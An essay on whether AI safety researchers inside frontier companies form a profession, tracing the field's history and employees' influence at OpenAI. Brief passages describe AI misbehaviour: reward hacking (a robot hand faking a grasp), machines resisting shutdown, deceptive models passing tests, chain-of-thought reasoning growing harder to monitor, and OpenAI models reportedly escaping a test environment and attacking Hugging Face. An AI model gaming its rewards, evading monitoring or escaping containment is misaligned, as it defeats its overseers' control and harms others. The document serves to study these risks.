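# AI Safety Researchers Inside Frontier AI Companies: Professional Standing and Independence

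## What a safety researcher is, and what makes an occupation a profession

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. All three employ safety researchers to study how advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, including human extinction, and how to prevent it. All three also sell these models, so the researchers look for dangers in products their employer depends on selling. It is an open question whether these researchers form a profession, as doctors or engineers do, or are specialised staff whose judgement carries only as much weight as management allows.

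These definitions matter more now that AI companies increasingly do safety research themselves, a shift described in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. They took over model building from universities in much the same way. OpenAI is the best documented of these companies, so its practices are easy to mistake for the industry's.

### The work called safety

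Alignment research tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In the usual method, people choose the better of two answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they chose. This works only if they can tell which answer is better. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe one proposed way around this limit, called debate. A model defends its answer against an opponent, often a copy of itself, and a person who could not have assessed the answer unaided decides which side won.

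Interpretability researchers study the intermediate computations by which a model turns an input into an output. They do this because a model capable of deception might pass every test of its behaviour, and only examining its internals would then reveal the problem. Other staff test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to explain how to synthesise a dangerous chemical. A common form of this testing is red-teaming, in which staff decide what an ill-intentioned user wants, knows and can do, and then play that user.

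When the testers find a danger, colleagues who work on safeguards against misuse try to contain it. They remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, and build filters that detect dangerous requests. Policy staff study how governments might regulate AI. They also help write the company's safety framework, the published rules that set which safeguards a model must have, based on its dangerous capabilities.

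From here on, "safety researcher" means a person whose main job is research or testing meant to reduce severe risks from AI. This includes an alignment theorist and someone who tests whether a model will help with bioweapons, but not a lobbyist in the policy department or a moderator who removes abusive images. Some people are hard to classify. For example, training on human preferences makes a model less likely to do harm and also makes it a better product, so the same engineer might do both safety research and product development.

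### Why the boundary changes the count

Three kinds of work are called safety, or something similar. Existential safety is work to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Product safety deals with the everyday harms of a commercial service, such as hateful output, leaked personal data or bad medical advice. AI ethics is the study of fairness and accountability, including whom these systems harm and who is responsible. The severe risks in the definition above include existential risks and lesser catastrophes, such as a terrorist attack planned with a model's help.

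According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and AI ethics both began to take shape as fields in the mid-2010s. Safety began with alignment, while ethics grew out of older work on the social effects of algorithms and gained momentum as deployed systems caused visible harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think separating the two is a mistake. On their view, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, so research on bias or privacy counts as much as research on rogue machines. They observe that safety researchers tend to accept this kind of definition but then talk as though only future catastrophes counted.

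Their objection is strong where the boundary determines whom governments consult as experts. A narrower group is more useful for judging independence inside a company, because the strain between employee and employer is greatest where an honest finding might be that a model should not be released at all. Tests for severe risks exist to make that finding possible. Fairness researchers can face the same conflict, and some have.

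The measured size of the field depends heavily on where its boundary is drawn. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected a little over 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to remove false matches, and kept 6,442 papers. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and those that matched both as mixed. Adding up these categories in three ways gives three different sizes for what looks like a single field.

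| | Safety only | Safety or mixed | Safety, mixed or ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 3,483 | 6,442 |
| Authors | 9,634 | 13,426 | 20,690 |
| Authors of two or more papers | 1,233 | 3,561 | 4,564 |

The widest count of papers is more than double the narrowest. Among people who published at least twice, who are more likely to have made a career of it, the widest count is nearly four times the narrowest. The mixed label is loose, because a paper gets it for a single keyword from the other list and an author gets it for writing one paper of each kind. Even the "safety only" column is broader than existential safety, because it includes work on making models robust to unfamiliar inputs, which makers of self-driving cars would also want. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, which is how companies release much of their research.

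Staff counts also depend on how safety is defined. A company that includes its content-filter engineers can truthfully report a far larger safety team than a critic who counts only those working on loss of control. The two groups are also socially distinct. Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5% of the collaborations involving a safety author were with another safety author. Safety researchers therefore mostly learn any standards they share from one another.

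### What sociologists mean by a profession

The American sociologist Eliot Freidson argued in *Theory and the Professions* (1989) that there are real differences between kinds of work, above all in who controls it. He was replying to some sociologists who held that "profession" is only ever a term of praise. The word is often used that way, but Freidson thought that treating it as nothing more meant ignoring those differences.

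An older approach was to study how occupations become professions. In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, Wilensky (1964) examined the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical sequence. People begin to do the work full time, then set up training, which eventually moves into universities. They form an association, campaign for legal protection of their territory, and adopt a formal code of ethics. Wilensky thought these outward signs mattered less than the combination of expertise that its holders exercise autonomously and a service ideal, the commitment to put the client's or the public's good before one's own gain. He expected very few occupations to reach the authority of medicine or law.

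He also described the kind of knowledge that could make an occupation a profession, and later called this the most original part of the article. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) explained that the knowledge must not be so general that laymen already have it, nor so narrow that someone could easily program it. Some safety work is too general and some is too narrow. Any educated person can follow, and dispute, the general argument that a very capable machine might escape control, and a company can automate the running of a fixed set of test questions. Judging whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them is closer to what Wilensky had in mind. It takes both book learning and a feel for the machines that people pick up by working beside those who have it.

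Andrew Abbott's book *The System of Professions* (1988) shifted attention from single occupations to the rivalry among them. Each occupation wants jurisdiction, the accepted right to deal with a certain kind of problem. A review of the book, *The system of professions*, gives the examples of psychotherapists, who took jurisdiction from the clergy, and of lawyers and accountants, who came to terms with each other. Abbott thought that abstract knowledge decides these contests. In a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), he remarked that beauticians have licences and estate agents have codes of ethics, but that only an occupation with a body of theory can redefine a problem as its own, as medicine did with alcoholism and obesity. At a frontier lab, the engineers who trained a model, the security staff, the lawyers and the product managers all have rival claims to decide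 when it is ready.

Freidson treated control as the central feature of a profession, which he defined as an occupation "whose members control recruitment, training and the work they do", and whose work requires theoretical knowledge and discretionary judgement. Only members may supervise the work or judge whether a colleague has done it well. In *Professionalism*, Freidson (2001) later compared this arrangement with two others: the market, where consumers have control, and bureaucracy, where managers do.

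An occupation that nobody else may judge can be lenient with its own members, and Freidson thought American doctors had deceived themselves about how well they policed one another. So a finding that safety researchers lack professional control would not by itself show that the public would be better off if they had it, because they too could all be confidently wrong about the risks.

### Five tests

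These accounts overlap enough to yield five tests of an occupation:

1. *Career.* Can a person do this work full time, over a working life, as something distinct from neighbouring jobs?
2. *Entry.* Is there a route in, by training or qualification, that employers and colleagues recognise?
3. *Peer standards.* Do fellow practitioners decide what counts as competent work, and does their verdict bind anyone?
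4. *Authority.* Do practitioners hold a decision right, here the formal power to approve, delay or stop a training run or a release, or may they only advise?
5. *Protection.* Can a practitioner refuse a task, or object to one, and keep a livelihood?

Career and entry come from the early steps of Wilensky's sequence. Peer standards and authority both come from Freidson's control over work, and are listed separately because an occupation can have peer standards without authority. None of the three sociologists lists protection as a separate item, but the service ideal requires it, because a duty to the public does little good if the employer can punish whoever acts on it.

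Being a salaried employee does not rule out passing all five tests, so the tests do not exclude safety researchers in advance. In most professions, as Freidson points out, salaried practice is far more common than independent practice, and the lone practitioner in his own office was never typical. In *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick use the term "heteronomous organisations" for employers whose professionals work inside a larger bureaucracy and under outside control. Hospitals and universities are the usual examples, and safety teams in AI companies work under the same conditions.

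Licensed engineers in the United States show how an employee can owe a duty that the employer did not set. To get a licence from a state board, an engineer normally needs an accredited degree, some years of supervised practice and passes in two examinations. Professions of this standing also make a public pledge to serve society's well-being, as the textbook chapter *What is a profession?* explains. The engineers' pledge is in the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which puts public safety first. Under the code, if an employer overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority.

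A licensed engineer's authority comes from her seal. Plans for a bridge need one, and she may lose her licence if she seals plans she knows to be unsafe. If she refuses, her employer can look for another engineer, but the replacement works under the same rule and answers to the same licensing board. The employer therefore has little to gain by replacing her, and this protects her independence more than personal courage does.

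Even here, protection is weak. The firm may still dismiss her, and whether she then has a legal claim depends on the state. Many states also exempt engineers who work on a manufacturer's own products, so someone who designs phones usually needs no licence, unlike someone who designs bridges. An AI model, as a manufactured product, looks more like the phone. There may also be a subtler danger. Using data on 490 professors, lawyers and engineers, Wilensky concluded that bureaucracy may weaken the service ideal more than it threatens autonomy. In that case, the employed professional keeps her freedom of judgement but gradually comes to judge as the firm would.

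### Why an occupation can stop halfway

An occupation can meet the criteria for career and entry but fail those for peer standards, authority and protection, because each requires the consent of different people. Wolinsky (1988), in *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited*, sets out Freidson's explanation in two stages. In the first, the occupation shows that its work is reliable and valuable, using training requirements, an association and a code of ethics. It can do most of this on its own. In the second, it gains autonomy, which is always granted by those with political and economic power once the public believes in the occupation's good faith. American medicine gained autonomy around 1910, after the Flexner report exposed the gap between medical knowledge and medical practice. Organised doctors promised to close the gap and received a near-monopoly in return.

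Social work, nursing and teaching have full-time careers and long-established training, but they never gained the same status or privilege. *Fighting the Enemy Within?* notes that sociologists often call them semi-professions.

A company that wants safety research done has good reason to create full-time posts and to welcome a supply of trained applicants. It has much less reason to let outsiders define good work, to let its own staff stop a launch, or to keep on a person who has embarrassed it. Safety researchers can write peer standards without permission, but they cannot make an employer honour them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code that would require researchers to share their research materials publicly, but a frontier lab employee who agreed with the code could still need the company's permission to comply.

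The small number of employers makes professional independence harder. Freidson argued that when a profession's clients are few, well organised and rich, they "will call many of the shots". He cited a study of Chicago lawyers in which the most prestigious, who worked in large firms serving corporations, had less power over their clients than neighbourhood lawyers had over theirs. High pay and prestige are therefore poor evidence of independence. A safety researcher at a frontier lab is more constrained than a corporate lawyer, because the lab is her employer, her only client and the owner of the model she studies.

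Established professions also include people whom no client can dismiss. Freidson noted that university training creates full-time teachers who do not have to practise for a living, and who develop the profession's knowledge and so help it keep control of that knowledge. As safety research moves into the companies, more of the people who develop its ideas depend on the firms whose models those ideas are meant to help evaluate.

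A company may voluntarily give its safety team some authority, for instance by requiring the team's approval in its safety framework, but it can replace that framework. An engineer's licence, by contrast, comes from a state board, and her firm cannot change the board's rules.

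## How safety research entered the companies, 2010 to 2022

In 2010 no large technology company had an AI safety team. The people who feared a catastrophe from advanced AI worked mostly in small non-profits and philosophy departments. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) gives most space to two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, hoping to build a safe superintelligent machine. The institute later switched from trying to hasten such a machine to studying its dangers, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

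Early safety researchers worked by argument. Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and fends off anyone who interferes. Nate Soares of MIRI and his colleagues analysed the off switch. A machine that values being shut down too little will resist, while one that values it too much will provoke its operators into pressing the button. Nobody could test these ideas in practice, because no system at the time resembled the machines in the arguments.

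Concern about AI risk predates all of today's prominent AI companies, according to *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a first-hand account by someone close to these circles since at least 2009. That rules out the now common suspicion that AI companies made up the danger to advertise their products, though a company could still have found the idea useful later.

### Dismissal by machine-learning researchers

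David Krueger began a master's degree in 2013 at the University of Montreal, then a leading centre for deep learning. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, underlies today's AI. In *Diary of a Doomer* he recalls expecting that the experts would have good reasons for not fearing extinction, would look forward to AI replacing humanity, or would not really have thought about it. He found that most had not really thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger said that it would eat the Earth, and the others looked at him as though he were mad.

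Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the subject hard to avoid. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, thought the people raising the alarm had read too much science fiction. He went on Radio Canada to play down the danger and posted the broadcast to his research group's mailing list. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, and the thread ran to 66 replies, 21 of them his and 11 Bengio's.

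Other senior figures were blunter. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, said the people who shared it were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that it was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. His remarks appear in *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018), an essay on the gap between the two camps.

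Etzioni's description left out Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who had been speaking publicly about the danger since 2013. Krueger remembers that deep-learning researchers dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that deep learning had overtaken. In Andrew Abbott's terms, the dispute was over jurisdiction. The researchers whose methods worked claimed the right to decide what counted as a real problem in AI, and even Russell lacked the standing to contradict them.

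Krueger describes ridicule more than lost jobs, and he went on to earn a doctorate and become a professor. The clearest harm he reports was to students. Around 2020, at every AI conference he attended, he spoke with about half a dozen students who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors called it a waste of time. A supervisor influences a student's topic and writes her references, so such disapproval can prevent a career from starting. Krueger is only one witness, writing years later and convinced that events have proved him right. However, he reprints his email to the mailing list in full, and it supports his account of the argument.

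Researchers may have been less hostile to safety concerns in private than their talk in the laboratory suggested. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Among the 352 who answered, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, on the order of human extinction. About 48% wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. Only about a fifth of those invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Even so, many researchers seem to have been concerned about AI's risks without thinking it was their job to work on them.

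### DeepMind and its ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do intellectual work as well as a person. They looked for money among the people who thought most about where AGI might lead. According to a *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference on a predicted explosion of machine intelligence, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Hassabis gave a talk there in August 2010. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, his real aim was to get a minute with the investor Peter Thiel, who funded the event. Thiel contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

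DeepMind's early investors included both people who wanted AGI soon and people who wanted it to be safe. Thiel had said at the previous year's Summit that he feared the great change would take too long to arrive. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested for nearly the opposite reason. Tallinn recalls approaching Hassabis after a talk in early 2011 because he thought AI companies ought to hear the safety argument. He ended up on DeepMind's board, where the company's progress fascinated him as a technologist and troubled him as a safety activist.

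Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million, according to Hodson. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history reports that Facebook had offered more, and that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough compute. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that during the negotiations both sides signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created. Hodson's source considered this solid legal protection for DeepMind. A second source said that all three founders sat on the panel.

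On paper this was a stronger decision right than any safety team has since obtained, because it rested on a contract that Google could not rewrite alone. But it covered a technology that did not exist, so it gave nobody a say over the products Google was releasing. The only known board members were DeepMind's own founders, who had reason to want control of their work whether or not it was dangerous. Outsiders also could not check how the arrangement worked. In January 2017 The Guardian reported that DeepMind had consistently refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever met.

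It had met at least once, if Mallaby is right. The review of his book describes a meeting at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, to which DeepMind had invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. In Hassabis's view, they listened to his plans and then used what they heard to start a rival, OpenAI.

Smaller oversight arrangements ended when Google reorganised. DeepMind's health division had set up an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. In November 2018, days after Google announced its own health division, DeepMind said the team would move into Google, and the panel ended. For years DeepMind's managers also negotiated for more independence for the whole company, and considered options including a partial spin-out and a non-profit legal structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a Wall Street Journal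 report that Alphabet, Google's parent, ended those talks in April 2021, and that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. DeepMind's founders had their greatest bargaining power just before they sold the company, and safety staff who joined later never had a comparable opportunity to negotiate.

### Puerto Rico and the first grants

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, brought the two camps together at a conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three DeepMind founders on the organising committee, along with Russell, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. The organisers excluded the press and forbade anyone to quote participants without permission. On Sunday evening Bostrom and Musk spoke on whether an intelligence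 explosion was science or fiction, and Legg and Yudkowsky sat on the panel.

Several younger participants soon took jobs at the companies. Ilya Sutskever became OpenAI's research director within the year. Paul Christiano later led alignment research there, and Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the local organisers, joined DeepMind to work on safety.

Musk put up $10 million for research. The institute received almost 300 proposals, and Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million over three years. That was a little over 1% of what Google had paid for DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later became one of the field's main funders, supplied $1,186,000 of the $7 million. The average grant was roughly $190,000 a team, or $63,000 a year, which might pay for a doctoral student. Most teams got less, because a single £1 million grant went to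 Bostrom's institute and a centre at Cambridge (University of Oxford, 2015, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*).

Expert reviewers had judged the proposals, so a computer scientist who won could list a peer-reviewed grant in AI safety on her record. This mattered more than the size of the grants. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, wrote that few AI researchers had worried about safety when the year began and that this "changed quickly". She was writing for the organisation that had run the conference, and the change in how researchers behaved was easier to see than any change in what they believed. According to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), Etzioni and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, attended the institute's second gathering, held in 2017 at Asilomar in California. Etzioni made his remark about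 the fringe after that gathering.

### OpenAI and a list of problems for engineers

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. It promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, free of any need to make a profit. In a message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk urged co-founder Greg Brockman to announce far more than $100 million, so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and proposed a $1 billion commitment. OpenAI later said the non-profit had received less than $140 million.

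Hassabis had hoped that the best developers would work in one team, which could slow down near the end of development if necessary. Musk distrusted any arrangement in which Google held the technology. Both could cite safety, and the outcome was two laboratories competing to build the same technology. Each had reason to employ safety researchers but also to proceed without waiting for them.

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It recast the old arguments as problems for machine-learning experiments, using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter (a harmful side effect). If it earned its reward for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision (reward hacking). Its owner could not inspect every room after every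 task, so it had to learn from sparse checks (scalable oversight). It should not experiment with a wet mop and an electrical socket (safe exploration). Behavior it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift). For each problem, the paper proposed experiments that a graduate student could run.

Amodei and his co-authors acknowledged more extreme scenarios in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" but argued that researchers could do useful work on accidents without invoking them. Krueger credits the paper, and the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with giving the subject some legitimacy. By then, strangers at conferences listened to him politely and changed the subject, as they might with a member of a cult. He later called the version of safety that became mainstream in these years "sanitized" because it left out extinction.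 Researchers could now make a career in safety if their results looked like machine learning, but arguments that could not be tested by experiment remained outside the mainstream.

Companies formed their first safety teams around this time. At DeepMind, Legg built a group that came to include Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and, from Bostrom's institute, Jan Leike. Orseau had worked with Stuart Armstrong of the same institute on *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which took up MIRI's off-switch problem for learning systems. The paper proved that Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, would not learn to avoid or seek interruption, and that a small change would give another algorithm the same property. Leike and seven colleagues followed with *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of eight miniature worlds, each built around one way an agent could go wrong. Two strong learning agents of the day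 failed to solve them satisfactorily. Amodei had meanwhile left Google to lead safety research at OpenAI, where Christiano joined him.

### Learning from human preferences

These two young teams then wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) together. Christiano, Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Legg and Amodei addressed the problem behind the paperclip story, that people cannot write down exactly what they want. They proposed that people judge behaviour instead of specifying it.

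A person watches two clips, a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and picks the better one. The software fits a reward model, a neural network that gives each moment of behaviour a score. If the scores for the first clip add up to *A* and those for the second to *B*, the model predicts that the person will choose the first with probability

*e*^*A* / (*e*^*A* + *e*^*B*).

If two clips have equal total scores, the software predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either one. If one clip's total is a point higher, the software gives it about a 73% chance of being chosen. The software adjusts the scores until its predictions fit the choices people have made. Meanwhile, the agent learns by trial and error to collect a high score, and the person compares new clips of its behavior.

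A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. Nobody had written a scoring rule for the task. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. The teams also found that the method teaches a system to do what looks good to the person judging, a weakness that has worried safety researchers ever since. A robot hand that should have been grasping a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

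OpenAI's safety researchers soon tried this on language. GPT-3, the company's 2020 large language model, had learned to continue text, so it often answered a question with more questions. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues had about forty contractors write example answers and rank the model's attempts, then used the rankings to train the model. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI made these models the default for its paying customers in January 2022 and used the same technique for ChatGPT that November.

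No earlier safety result had been worth so much money to a company. Krueger thinks this is why machine-learning researchers became interested in alignment, when curiosity and fear of extinction had not been enough. Within a few years, he writes, the whole field came to accept a problem that most researchers had dismissed. The 2017 authors rose in standing. Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper and Amodei the last, and by then Amodei ran all research at OpenAI.

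The same careers show that it had become hard to tell who was a safety researcher, since work on preferences served both safety and the product. Krueger helped write a 2018 research agenda on reward models and insisted that it highlight how little reward models did to show whether a system was trustworthy. He thought the techniques worked well enough to make AI very useful but not to make it safe.

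Christiano defended the research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that harder forms of oversight build on this simple one, so somebody had to get it working first, and that companies would soon have found something similar anyway. Critics replied that the research had made ChatGPT possible and so drew a great deal of money into the AI race. Christiano's first argument is the stronger, since debate and related proposals need a working version of learning from human judgements. His second is hard to test, and a company could say the same of almost any advance. RLHF improved the product, so its success is weak evidence of how a company would treat safety work that delayed one.

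### The founding of Anthropic

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns and took $1 billion from Microsoft, and in 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3. That December it announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with several colleagues to start a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. The group, which included Brown, Olah and Amodei's sister Daniela, founded Anthropic early in 2021. In May Anthropic announced a $124 million investment round led by Jaan Tallinn.

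The founders have explained several times why they left OpenAI. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in March 2022, the Amodeis described a focused bet by a small group who already agreed about research and safety. Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group had shared two convictions at OpenAI: that models would keep improving with more compute, and that they would also need alignment work. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he denied that they had left over the Microsoft deal or commercialisation itself, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. He said they had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to go about it, and he had concluded that arguing with someone else's vision was less productive than pursuing one's own.

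These accounts agree, but they come from people who by then ran a competitor and had reason to be tactful. They include no specific safety decision that the founders fought and lost. The most telling fact is that Amodei was in charge of OpenAI's research and still thought it easier to found a company than to change OpenAI's direction from inside.

### The five tests in 2016 and 2022

| | 2016 | 2022 |
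|---|---|---|
| Career | A few posts at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, and some at non-profits | Established teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Entry | A machine-learning background and the right acquaintances | Much the same, with the first mentoring programmes |
| Peer standards | A shared list of problems | Shared methods and conference review, with no force over releases |
| Authority | A secret board with power over a future technology | Advice at OpenAI and DeepMind; executive control at Anthropic |
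| Protection | Ordinary employment law | The same, with better prospects elsewhere |

Apart from the growth in numbers, the clearest change was that by 2022 a person could spend years in safety research and change employers without leaving the field. Leike went from Oxford to DeepMind and in 2021 to OpenAI, where he led alignment research. Christiano left OpenAI that year and set up a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. How people entered the field had changed much less. There was no qualification in AI safety that employers would recognise, and companies hired people based on their machine-learning work.

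Researchers described the weakness of reward models in print in 2017 and again in 2018, and their colleagues broadly accepted it. This agreement was more like scientists' acceptance of a finding than engineers' standards for when a bridge may open, and it had no bearing on whether a company could sell a model that relied on the method.

Authority is harder to judge, because companies had begun to consult people before releases without saying how much influence those people had. Schuett writes in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* that DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. No frontier lab had yet published a safety framework. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and says it chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public.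 The people who made that choice had backgrounds in safety, but they made it as owners and executives. According to Mallaby's history, discussed in *Book review*, OpenAI released ChatGPT somewhat hastily later that year because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Anthropic's restraint therefore did not keep such a product off the market, and may have contributed to OpenAI's haste.

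In 2022, a well-known safety researcher who fell out with her employer could expect to find another job, and a few could expect to find investors. This protection was a real improvement on 2016, but it came from a shortage of skilled people and helped only those willing to leave. A researcher who objected to a release and wanted to stay had no more right to her job than in 2016.

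## Two defences of how the companies employ safety researchers

Some defenders of the present arrangement argue that safety research is an established occupation whose members have real influence, well beyond the chance to change jobs, because skilled people are scarce and the companies cannot do without them. Other defenders, including OpenAI's chief research officer, think safety should be part of all research at a company rather than the work of a separate group. A company can make both arguments at once, but the first calls for a stronger safety profession, while the second makes such a profession less necessary.

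### Influence through access and scarcity

The argument from influence has three premises:

1. To find out what a new model can do, and why it misbehaves, a researcher needs the model itself, a lot of compute and colleagues who know how they trained it. Only the companies have all of these.
2. A researcher on the staff can take a finding straight to the people who decide what to build and when to release it.
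3. Few people are good enough at this research, so executives who ignore them risk losing them to a competitor.

If all three are true, safety researchers can change what a company does without having a licence or a decision right.

The premise about access has the best support. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their work as safety researchers at OpenAI, which fired them at the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak had helped find out why the chain of thought of the company's Astra-class models, the reasoning they write while working out an answer, had become harder to monitor. Safety staff read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. An outsider with access to the models might have noticed the change, but could hardly have found the cause without knowing how OpenAI had trained them. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an external evaluator,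 when it investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The three write that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". They also say they could raise concerns and disagree openly until the week they were dismissed. Having just lost their jobs, they had little reason to flatter OpenAI, so their account is good evidence that the access and the open debate were real.

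Their careers also suggest an established occupation, since Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni all changed employers while doing recognisably the same work. Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. Wang led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute and then co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, where he studied misalignment from outside the companies.

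Career advisers who specialise in AI risk also recommend some of these jobs, mainly because they give a researcher stronger models, better information and more capable collaborators than she would have elsewhere. They argue that this access means a safety post can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall. The researcher also learns things she can use in later jobs, and one company's good practice can spread to others. After Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar ones within about a year.

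The same advisers are much more cautious about influence. They regard the chance to affect a company's culture or decisions as a bonus, and advise against taking a job mainly for it. They also warn that colleagues may gradually talk a newcomer out of her worries, and that the pay makes it hard to leave. This last warning weakens the premise about scarcity, because a threat to resign works only if the employer believes it.

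### What employees have changed

Curi (2026) makes the most detailed claims of influence in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, an Axios report on what she calls a "small cadre of elite AI researchers". Competition for these researchers in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies also let them comment quite freely on social media about the race to build AI. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. Most of her examples come from OpenAI.

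One concerns a political donation. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give money to candidates.) The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that the group expected the money by the end of March but never received it. OpenAI employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt by company leaders to block regulation, although Brockman said he had made it in a personal capacity.

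The company then distanced itself from the group. According to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon showed employees a preview of a blog post on 1 June. OpenAI said publicly that month that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after that statement, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt "terrible" about how much the super PAC had distracted them, and that he had no plans to give more.

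This is the strongest of the cases, because Brockman mentioned the effect on staff. But he had already missed the date for the second payment, and in May he had said that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. A rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, attributes the decision to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it has an interest in saying so. Its best-known support from OpenAI came too late to affect the decision. In *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, Fearn (2026) reported in July that seven employees had given the Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000, which is less than 1% of what Brockman withheld. Leading the Future could manage without his money, because the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had given it $50 million.

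Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company's position did change over a few months. In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for some catastrophes, including ones that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic opposed it. By late May, a different Illinois bill had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 with the support of AI companies, according to the magazine Governing. That law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

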